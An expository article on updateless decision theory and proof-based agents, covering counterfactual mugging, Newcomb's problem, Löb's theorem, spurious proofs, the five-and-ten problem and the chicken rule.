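# Updateless decision theory with provable utility guarantees, and its extension to logical inductors

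## Background: policies, proofs and Löb's theorem

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose. Under most versions, the agent should update its beliefs on what it observes and then take the action that looks best. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it should instead follow the policy that is best according to its prior beliefs, the ones it held before observing anything. A policy is a function from possible observations to actions. The agent uses its observation only to look up the action that the chosen policy assigns to it.

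An agent that is a computer program needs a way to work out what would follow from each policy. One exact version of UDT searches for formal proofs of what each policy guarantees. A later line of work tries to replace the proofs with the probabilities of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. Both approaches need a little mathematical logic, above all Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

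### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when Omega appears, reports that the coin came up tails, and asks for the money.

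Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

- pay when asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse when asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying anyway. The agent will never meet Omega again, nothing else in the world depends on the payment, and the agent had no chance to bind itself by contract beforehand. He also makes the coin deterministic, so there are no parallel worlds where it landed heads and the agent gains from being willing to pay. A UDT agent still pays, because even after seeing the result it evaluates its policy from the standpoint it had before the toss.

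Agents that follow the two best-known rival theories refuse to pay once they know that the coin fell tails. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by the expected utility conditional on taking it, so at that point both count only the lost $100. Yet either agent would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, calls this conflict over time dynamic inconsistency. An EDT agent will commit at any moment before it learns the result, but a CDT agent will commit only before Omega has examined it, since after that its choice can no longer cause Omega's prediction. Either agent can also end up paying without a prior commitment if it thinks it might itself be the simulation inside Omega's prediction, which gives it an ordinary reason to hand over the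 money.

One of Nesov's readers responded by proposing No-mega, an equally reliable being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. With Nesov's amounts, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Some replied that No-mega is irrelevant because Omega has already turned up in the story, but this reply updates on an observation, which an updateless agent may not do. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends on its prior, and a strange enough prior would favor refusing.

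### Choosing whole policies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, because "condition on what you see, then take the best-looking action" is itself a policy, but the reverse is not true. In their example, which involves no coin toss, a researcher who can perfectly predict a stock-trading program can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a program that conditions on the virus pays, and the researcher therefore blackmails it. If the program's policy is to refuse, he predicts this and doesn't release the virus. The argument assumes that policies should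 be compared from the prior, which someone who thinks an agent facing Omega should care only about its present prospects will not accept.

Wei Dai first stated UDT as an algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of August 2009. The agent is a program S with access to its own source code. It receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. The world is another program, P, which runs S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. What happens if S returns Y is then a question about how P will run if every call of S on input X returns Y. The same approach applies to programs that never call S but run something logically equivalent to it. An agent unsure which program the world is can hold a list of candidates P1, P2, P3 and so on, with a utility function over their possible histories. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" computes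 the probability of each history given each Y, and S returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Dai left that subroutine as an open problem, and proof search is one attempt to solve it.

This procedure involves no updating. If a world program never calls S on X and does not otherwise depend on the result, it contributes the same amount whatever Y is, so it does not affect the comparison and its probability need not be set to zero. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads, and starts the agent with $100. In the heads run, the agent ends with $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses. In the tails run, it ends with $10,100 if Omega's prediction routine returns "pay" and $100 otherwise. The average over the two runs is $5,050 for paying and $100 for refusing, the same difference of $4,950 as before. An agent that receives the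 input "heads" still counts the tails run, because the prediction routine in that run depends on what S returns on "heads".

The *Timeline of decision theory* records that Dai had not yet named the theory. This version, now called UDT 1.0, picks the output for each observation separately. In February 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, Dai reported a game in which this method fails. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each copy picks A or B without communicating with the other. If they pick differently, both get $10; otherwise both get nothing.

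When UDT 1.0 receives "1", it has to work out what returning A would imply about its output on "2". If returning A implies that the output on "2" is also A, then by symmetry returning B would imply B, so the copies always match and neither choice earns anything. If returning A instead implies that the output on "2" is B, then A and B both look worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and may as well choose A. The copy that receives "2" reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both earn nothing.

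Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, sets the input aside and first compares all the mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four in this game, and two of them, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", are worth $10. Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, so they settle on the same mapping, and only then does each look up its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

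EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where f is a policy, the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest EU and, on input X, returns f\*(X). The search itself makes no use of X.

UDT 1.0 can fail even when there is no tie between options. The LessWrong article has a variant in which the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from what a simulation of it would choose on seeing the other side. Suppose the agent's prior makes it nearly certain that it takes $10 on the other side. Then it does best to take $10 on this side too. The same reasoning applies on the other side, so the belief turns out to be true. UDT 1.1 compares the policy "$20 either way" with the alternatives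 and takes the $20. An agent using UDT 1.0 would win both games if it had better beliefs about its own other outputs, but the coordination would then come from those beliefs, not from the decision rule. UDT 1.1 requires more computation, because with k actions and n possible observations there are kⁿ policies to compare. Dai claimed this fix only for agents that share their source code and preferences, and he doubted that logical correlation alone would produce good outcomes among agents that do not.

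### Newcomb's problem

Besides choosing policies, UDT must specify what an agent should take to follow from its choice. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent may take the closed box or both boxes. A CDT agent takes both, reasoning that the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

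The agent's observations cannot vary here, so a policy is just an action, and choosing one instead of the other makes no difference. In Dai's framing, UDT takes one box because the predictor runs S, or something equivalent, so the output of S enters the world program twice, once in the prediction and once in the choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe the idea as changing the output of the agent's algorithm wherever it is computed, instead of changing one physical movement and holding the rest of the world fixed.

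In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees the million before it chooses. Policies matter again, because the predictor decides whether to fill the large box based on what the agent would do if it saw the box full. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational agent takes both boxes, because that leaves it $1,000 better off for certain. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with a million and that most of those who take both leave with $1,000. As in the dispute over paying Omega, the disagreement is about whether the outcomes for agents with a given disposition matter to the rationality of a single choice, and no theorem of logic settles it.

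UDT still faces a technical difficulty. A deterministic program S has exactly one output on a given input, so "S returns Y" is mathematically false for every Y but one. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent with an accurate enough description of itself assigns these false statements probability zero, which leaves probabilities conditional on them undefined. Formal proof offers a way around this, because "if S returns Y, then the utility is u" is an ordinary mathematical sentence and may have a short proof that does not require computing what S returns.

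### What Peano arithmetic can prove about itself

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a computer can check any proposed proof. It can also list all proofs one after another, which is what a program does when it "searches for a proof". PA can also describe computations, and whenever a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does.

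A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound.

Since sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, one can code them as numbers, and PA can then express facts about its own proofs as facts about numbers. For a sentence X, write □X for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of X in PA". Boxes can nest: as *A primer on provability logic* sets out the translation, □□X becomes the sentence "□X is provable in PA". A reader has to keep X, which is about whatever it is about, apart from □X, which is about the existence of a proof. The box obeys three rules:

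1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
2. PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
3. PA proves □X → □□X.

With ⊥ standing for a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1, the sentence "PA is consistent" is ¬□⊥.

UDT also needs programs that refer to their own source code, which is possible without an infinite regress. Let D be a template program with a blank for some text t, beginning with the instruction "take t, write a quoted copy of t into t's own blank, and call the result e". Filling the blank in D with a quoted copy of D gives a complete program. When it runs, it writes a quoted copy of D into D's blank, so e is exactly the text of the running program. Later instructions can use e, for example to search for proofs about what e will output. The same trick shows that for any property arithmetic can express, there is a sentence G such that PA proves G equivalent to the claim that G has the property.

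In 1931 Kurt Gödel applied this to the property of being unprovable and obtained a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by rule 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. Hence, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) explains how the second incompleteness theorem follows from formalising this argument inside the theory itself. PA then proves ¬□⊥ → G. If PA proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would also prove G, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. The result concerns provability in one particular system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses, and a different theory may well prove that PA is consistent.

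### Löb's theorem

Anyone who takes PA to be sound accepts, for every sentence X, that if PA proves X, then X is true (□X → X). Löb showed in 1955 that PA itself proves this implication only when it also proves X, however harmless the implication looks.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

PA therefore proves □X → X only if it already proves X. The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, chosen so that PA proves L ↔ (□L → X). Suppose that PA proves □X → X.

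1. PA proves L → (□L → X), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By rules 1 and 2, PA proves □L → (□□L → □X).
3. By rule 3, PA proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □X.
4. By the supposition, □X → X. So PA proves □L → X.
5. But □L → X is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and by rule 1 it proves □L.
6. From □L and step 4, PA proves X.

The supposition enters only at step 4; the first three steps hold for any X whatever.

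The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence H is true if PA proves H ↔ □H, which makes H equivalent to its own provability. H is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not, and neither case leads to a contradiction. But PA proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H, and H is true. Taking ⊥ for X instead gives Gödel's second theorem again, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proves that statement, it also proves a contradiction.

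### The ladder of consistency statements

Someone who accepts the axioms of PA will also accept that they are consistent, though the axioms do not prove it. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes the natural remedy, which is to add their consistency as a new axiom. The resulting theory, PA+1, proves that PA is consistent, but Gödel's theorem applies to PA+1 too, so it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom gives PA+2, and one can continue this way indefinitely, with each theory proving the consistency of those before it but not its own.

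The ladder can be written compactly using the box. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, the negation of the added axiom. So "PA+1 is consistent" amounts to ¬□□⊥, "PA+2 is consistent" amounts to ¬□□□⊥, and PA+n is PA together with the axiom ¬□…□⊥, which has n boxes. If PA is sound, all these axioms are true. Consistency alone would not guarantee this, since a consistent but unsound PA might prove □⊥, and PA+1 would then be inconsistent.

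A program that outputs B shows what each step up the ladder adds. PA proves that the program does not output A by tracing the computation. It cannot prove that PA contains no proof of "the program outputs A", because PA would then have proved its own consistency. PA+1 can prove this, because a proof of "the program outputs A" would contradict the traced computation, and the new axiom rules out contradictions in PA. PA+1 cannot prove the corresponding fact about its own proofs, which first becomes provable in PA+2.

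## Choosing the policy with the best provable guarantee

Proof-based UDT searches for proofs in PA of what each policy implies. As in Dai's version, the agent and the world are both programs. The agent, A(), outputs one policy from a finite list. The world, U(), runs A() and outputs a utility, also from a finite list. For any policy p and number u, "A() = p → U() ≥ u" is then a sentence of arithmetic, and the agent chooses its policy by the following rule.

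1. For each policy p, find the largest u for which PA proves A() = p → U() ≥ u. This u is the provable guarantee of p.
2. Output the policy with the largest provable guarantee.

The arrow is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. A() outputs only one policy, so every conditional about another policy is true, whatever u it mentions, and an agent that relied only on true conditionals could still choose badly. A reader of Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the LessWrong post that first set out a rule of this kind, gave an example in which the world returns 1,000 if the agent outputs 1 and 5 if it outputs 2. Suppose the agent outputs 2. Then "if the agent outputs 1, the utility is 1" and "if the agent outputs 2, the utility is 5" are both true, and an agent comparing them would choose 2. A search for proofs finds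 "if the agent outputs 1, the utility is 1,000", which follows from the world program alone.

Slepnev's post also explains why it makes sense to act on the best conditional found. Most of the conditionals that the agent proves have a false first part. The one it acts on is an exception, because the agent makes its first part true by acting on it. If PA is sound, the second part is then true as well. This gives the basic fact about the rule:

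**If PA is sound, the agent's utility is at least as large as the provable guarantee of every policy.**

To see this, let p\* be the policy the agent outputs and u\* its guarantee. PA proves A() = p\* → U() ≥ u\*, so by soundness this conditional is true. Since A() = p\*, it follows that U() ≥ u\*, and no other policy has a guarantee above u\*. The argument covers only the policy the agent follows. As the same reader noted, it gives no comparable meaning to claims about what the agent would have received had it done something else.

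### Versions of the rule

Slepnev's 2010 agent chooses a single action by looking for proofs of sentences of the form A() = a → U() = u, which give exact utilities. It examines every proof up to a fixed length and returns the action with the highest u it found. The program could be written today but would be far too slow to be practical. It always halts, even when the world contains a second copy of it, because it searches for proofs about U() without running U(). Its weakness is the length limit, which the programmer has to supply and cannot determine by inspecting the world program.

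A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever halts, removes the limit. A program that searches the proofs of PA and stops if it finds one of X halts if and only if PA proves X, so the oracle can settle every question about provability in PA. No one can build an agent with such an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein, who also rely on one, reply that their algorithm is meant to define what choosing the best policy is, so it doesn't have to be runnable.

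*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post from January 2012, introduced lower bounds to handle utilities that are real numbers, which a program cannot in general compare exactly ("cousin_it" is Slepnev's username). The agent spends a fixed number of steps listing proofs of A() = a → U() ≥ u, where u is a fraction, and returns the action with the highest u. If the best attainable utility is irrational, no fraction u is the largest lower bound, but a long enough search will still find one higher than any utility the worse actions can achieve.

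One reader suggested also looking for upper bounds, and acting once the intervals for different actions no longer overlap. The author objected that this can fail in Newcomb's problem. If PA quickly proved that the agent does not take one box, it would also prove that taking one box yields exactly 0, and the agent would take both boxes. With lower bounds alone, an absurdly low bound for an action does no harm, because the agent may still find a higher one.

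The remaining design choice is whether to search over single actions or whole policies. In counterfactual mugging, U() can compute the average over the two sides of the coin, and PA then proves A() = pay → U() = 4,950 and A() = refuse → U() = 0. The probabilities are fractions inside the world program, so the proofs need no theory of probability. A search over single actions can fail in Dai's game with the two numbered copies. To prove that returning A on "1" earns $10, PA must prove that the agent returns B on "2". Without that proof, the guarantee for either letter is $0. PA immediately proves that the policy "A on 1, B on 2" earns $10.

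Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm searches over policies. It takes descriptions of the world E() and the agent A(), together with a list of outcomes in order of preference:

```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, starting from the best:
        for each policy p:
            if PA proves "A() = p → E() = o", output p
    if nothing was found, output the first policy on the list
```

They run it on a version of their blackmail story in which the researcher makes his prediction from the program's original source code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if the program isn't blackmailed, −100 if it is blackmailed and pays, and −150 if it is blackmailed and refuses. The search starts with outcome 0 and finds no proof that paying leads to it, because the researcher blackmails a program that would pay. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the program outputs "refuse".

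### The 2011 oracle agent on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev and Nesov's agent, which Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes, looks for the exact utilities of actions and has an oracle for provability in a formal theory S, which can be PA. Action 1 is to take the closed box and action 2 is to take both. The world program for Newcomb's problem is:

```
U():
    open   := 1,000
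    closed := 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1, return closed
    otherwise return open + closed
```

The first use of A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent is:

```
A():
    1. if S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a
    2. for each action a, find a u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
       (if some action has no such u, break down without acting)
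    3. return the action with the highest u
```

Step 1, known as the chicken rule, protects the agent from proofs that an action has bad consequences when those proofs work only because the agent does not take that action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) announced Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's result that, for one class of simple agents, which know the order of their own proof search, only such a rule guarantees optimal behavior.

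**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000.

*Proof.* If A() = 1, the closed box holds 1,000,000 and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the closed box is empty and U() returns 1,000. Both derivations use only the code of U().

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

*Proof.* Suppose S also proves A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this gives A() = 1 → 42 = 1,000,000, so S proves A() ≠ 1. By Step 1, the agent then returns 1, unless it checked action 2 first and S also proves A() ≠ 2, in which case it returns 2. Either way, the agent takes an action that S proves it does not take, so S is unsound. The same argument works for any other number and for action 2.

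If S is sound, step 1 never applies, step 2 finds exactly 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns 1, so the agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000. A version that uses lower bounds doesn't need Lemma 2. PA proves that taking one box guarantees at least 1,000,000. If a sound search runs long enough to find this proof, the agent must get at least 1,000,000, which is possible only if it takes one box.

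Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make S inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The difference matters because a theory can be consistent but unsound. For example, let S be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, which is a consistent theory if PA is. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. S proves that S proves everything, so it proves that step 1 returns action 1. S then proves A() = 1, and therefore A() ≠ 2, but it does not prove A() ≠ 1 because it is consistent. So the real agent passes over action 1, finds the proof of A() ≠ 2, and takes both boxes.

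Commenters on the post worked out which consistency assumption the argument needs. If PA proved A() ≠ a for the action a that the agent checks first, the agent would return a, and PA could verify this by checking the proof. PA would then be inconsistent. For the second action, b, PA would also have to prove that the search concerning a found nothing. PA cannot do this, because it would amount to proving its own consistency, but PA+1 can. A proof of A() ≠ b in PA would therefore make PA+1 inconsistent. So for two actions it is enough that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+2, which has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, can prove that the agent takes one box. PA cannot prove it, since a proof of A() = 1 would yield A() ≠ 2 and trigger step 1. The agent searches only the proofs of S, and the argument belongs to a stronger theory. This answers one reader's objection that the argument refutes itself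 because the agent would find a proof of its own action in any theory able to carry out the argument.

### Finding the copies

The Newcomb program contains two explicit calls to A(). A reader of the 2010 post asked why the agent should use proofs there, when it could replace itself with "always output 1", run the world, do the same for 2, and keep the better result. This shortcut works for the Newcomb program but fails when the world contains the agent in some other form.

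Suppose the agent A() plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program B() that has the same code under a different name. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent substitutes "always cooperate" for A() and leaves B() unchanged, it learns how B() plays against a program that always cooperates. B() would defect against that program and against one that always defects. The agent therefore concludes that it should defect, its copy concludes the same, and each gets 1.

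A search for proofs avoids this mistake. PA can prove A() = B() by comparing the code, and from this it can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Soares and Fallenstein run their algorithm on this game in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. It finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

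The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. Soares and Fallenstein consider a rival approach that represents the world as a graph with one node for the agent's algorithm. Whoever draws the graph must recognize that algorithm everywhere it occurs, even in obfuscated code or another programming language. The proof-based rule has no separate step for this, because any proof of what follows from A() = p must already account for the copies. In Slepnev's formulation, if S proves that some scrambled world program is equivalent to U(), the agent does as well in the scrambled world as in the original.

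The benefit is limited by what PA can prove. When two players are not copies, or have slightly different payoffs, PA may prove very little about how one player's move depends on the other's. Slepnev explains why in the discussion of the 2010 post. Proving that such an agent will make a particular choice also means proving that it finds no proof of a better outcome, and this requires the consistency of the system it searches.

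### Optimal relative to a theory

In a deterministic world, the agent will take one particular action, and it is hard to say what makes that action better than the ones it will not take. Slepnev's oracle agent addresses this by returning whichever action the theory S proves optimal, if there is one, so optimality is relative to S. Although the agent's action is determined, S cannot prove which action it will be, so each action can still have consequences in S that do not depend on a proof that the agent will not take it.

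Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has no chicken rule, but they give a similar argument for when it evaluates its own policies. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ p for some policy p. A false premise implies anything, so PA also proves that p leads to the best outcome on the list. The search therefore ends in its first round, with p or another policy that provably leads to the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent cannot output p, so it outputs another policy and actually gets the best outcome. If PA refutes no policy, it proves at most one outcome for each, since proving two different outcomes would refute the policy. The agent then takes the policy with the best provable outcome. Soares and Fallenstein credit the result to the consistency of PA, but, like Lemma 2, it needs more than consistency.

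An agent can be optimal in this sense and still do poorly. In another of Slepnev's examples, which Soares and Fallenstein retell, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to adapt. The agent proves that the human writes 9, so the most it can guarantee itself is $1, by writing 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can hurt an agent.

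Slepnev also limits his claim to worlds in which the utility depends on what the agent returns. A world that gives utility for having a particular source code can penalize any decision rule. He calls such problems unfair and writes that he has no strong argument that his agent succeeds on exactly the fair ones.

### The guarantee as a worst case

A theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every model of the theory, that is, in every way of filling in the facts that its axioms leave open. The provable guarantee of p is therefore the lowest utility in any model where the agent outputs p. Suppose PA proves that policy p yields either 10 or 1,000 but does not settle which, while policy q provably yields 11. The guarantee of p is 10, so the rule chooses q. The rule does not use degrees of confidence, so it would choose q even if every mathematician would bet heavily on the 1,000.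 It counts a bet on any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes at its losing value, whatever the odds. The models include some that nobody takes seriously, such as those in which PA is inconsistent, because PA cannot rule them out.

The guarantee is a worst case only over what the theory leaves undecided. Chance events written into U(), such as the coin flip in counterfactual mugging, still contribute their expected utility.

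Lower bounds and exact utilities can lead to different choices. If q yields 5 instead of 11, the lower-bound rule chooses p, which guarantees at least 10. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm finds no single outcome that p provably leads to, so it skips p and outputs q, although p is provably better. The 2011 agent does not choose, because one of its options has no proved utility.

### Options with no proved value

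If PA can prove that U() never falls below some minimum, then every policy has a guarantee of at least that minimum, so the lower-bound rule can always compare policies. The other versions need a convention for what to do when a proof is missing.

| Version | What it looks for | Extent of the search | If one option has no proved value | If no option has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev, 2010 | exact utilities of actions | proofs up to a fixed length | ignores it | returns a random action or zero |
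| Slepnev and Nesov, 2011 | exact utilities of actions | all proofs | breaks down | breaks down |
| *Rational vs. real utilities*, 2012 | lower bounds for actions | a fixed number of steps | ignores it | leaves this open |
| Soares and Fallenstein | exact outcomes of policies | all proofs | ignores it | outputs the first policy |

The entry "random action or zero" comes from Slepnev's offhand reply to a reader who asked what the 2010 agent should do if it finds nothing. Soares and Fallenstein's default is just as arbitrary, and they acknowledge that their algorithm can identify the best policy only if PA proves that the policy leads to a good outcome. They expect problems in worlds with chance, and in worlds where other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do.

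The strictest of these conventions has the agent break down, and a reader of the 2011 post proposed relaxing it. The agent would treat an action with no provable utility as having utility 0, and would take the best action with a provable positive utility if there was one. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. Such worlds often arise from games between players in asymmetrical positions, and he did not want to suggest he had a good solution for those games.

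## Proofs that make themselves true

A conditional about an action the agent does not take can be misleading even when it is provable. If the agent is an ordinary program that halts with output a, PA can verify the computation, so it proves A() = a and, for any other action b, A() ≠ b. It therefore also proves A() = b → U() = u for every u. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev points out that in a computable universe one can prove that a different choice would have made Santa appear. A program acts sensibly only because it finds more relevant proofs first.

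Ordinary "what if" questions don't behave like this. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture, widely thought false, that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim that the cryptography securing the internet would fail if P = NP seems just as correct after someone proves that P ≠ NP. Yet in formal logic everything follows from a refuted assumption, including that the cryptography would hold. They call a "what if" with a logically impossible premise a counterpossible. A deterministic agent needs counterpossibles to evaluate the actions it will not take, and proof-based UDT uses provable conditionals in their place.

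The substitute can fail through a spurious proof, which shows that an action has bad consequences but works only because the agent does not take that action. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent A() can take $5 or $10, and the world program U() returns the amount it takes as its utility. The agent has an oracle for provability in PA but no chicken rule. For each action a, it tests the possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u. It then takes the action with the higher u.

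Suppose the agent tests utility 5 first for action 5, and utility 0 first for action 10. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the following derivation for this case. An asterisk marks the steps that depend on the search order.

1. PA proves A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the code of the world.
2. (\*) PA proves that the agent keeps 5 as the value of action 5.
3. PA proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent has only one output.
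4. PA proves □(A() = 5) → □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a refuted premise implies anything.
5. (\*) PA proves that if □(A() = 5), the agent keeps 0 as the value of action 10.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, PA proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5.

If PA is sound, the agent takes the $5. PA also proves the sensible conditional A() = 10 → U() = 10, but the agent never reaches it because its search for action 10 has already stopped at 0.

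Both marked steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof before any competing proof". Step 5 requires PA to prove that the agent tests 0 before 10 for action 10, which is easy because the order is written in the agent's source code. If the agent tests 10 first, it keeps 10 and takes the $10. The marked steps cannot be available for both actions. If they were, the same argument with the actions exchanged would prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

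*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a version in which a default action plays the role of the search order. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking 5 yields x and taking 10 yields y, where x > y. If it finds one, it takes 5; otherwise it takes 10. Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". If PA proves P, the agent finds the proof and takes 5, which makes both halves of P true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P and, by Löb's theorem, P. The argument has no counterpart for 10, because only a proof in favor of 5 can change what the agent does. A longer search leads to a worse outcome, since an agent that gave up early would take the $10.

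Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks at short proofs first. It takes the $10 here because the sensible proofs are very short. But if someone replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the sensible proofs get longer while the spurious one stays about the same length.

Adding uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% confident it faces a five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. Uncertainty about its own hardware gives every action a positive probability, but it can lead the agent to expect absurd consequences from unusual actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always turns left and expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. If that is why it turns left, its reasoning is faulty. Agents that use logical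 inductors also face a version of the five-and-ten problem, and a later puzzle, Troll Bridge, uses a similar Löbian argument.

### A valid proof from a bad source

An agent can be misled even if it checks every step of the argument it acts on. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) separates the agent from the program that finds its proofs:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
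    otherwise return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u",
        return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

The agent A receives a proof P from the searcher Q. It acts on P only if P is valid and establishes that some action is at least as good as any alternative. Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". The searcher Q goes through all proofs, looking only for a proof of X, and returns it if it finds one. (A proof cannot be long enough to contain a full copy of itself, so X refers to the program that produces the proof.)

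If X is provable, Q finds the proof, A checks it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X. The agent receives a valid proof that action 1 is best and gets 5, although U() would return 10 for any other action.

Slepnev concludes that UDT's "mathematical intuition" must do more than return only valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead the agent to arbitrary actions. This can happen even if the searcher isn't malicious. Suppose the world performs a long, complicated computation before it returns the 10. Any natural proof that action 2 is best must include that computation, while the spurious proof for action 1 can leave it out and stays about the same length. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may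 then find the spurious proof first, even though this search order looks like an innocent design choice. If the long computation ends by returning 0 instead of 10, the same searcher can lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

To filter out such proofs, a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested rejecting a conditional P → Q if "not P" or Q alone has a shorter proof. The reply was that one can alter a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee based on this test would depend on how the system lists its proofs. The reader also suggested trusting a conditional if one can prove it without examining the agent's code. That is sufficient in Newcomb's problem, but the reader doubted that it is necessary in general.

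### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy changes the agent rather than the proofs. The agent immediately takes any action that its theory proves it will not take. Nesov formulated this in 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and later noticed that it gives a much cleaner result when the agent has an oracle.

**If the theory is sound, it does not prove A() ≠ a for any action a.**

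Otherwise the agent would take an action that the theory proves it does not take, as in the proof of Lemma 2. That proof concerned Newcomb's problem, but this step does not use U(), so it holds for every world.

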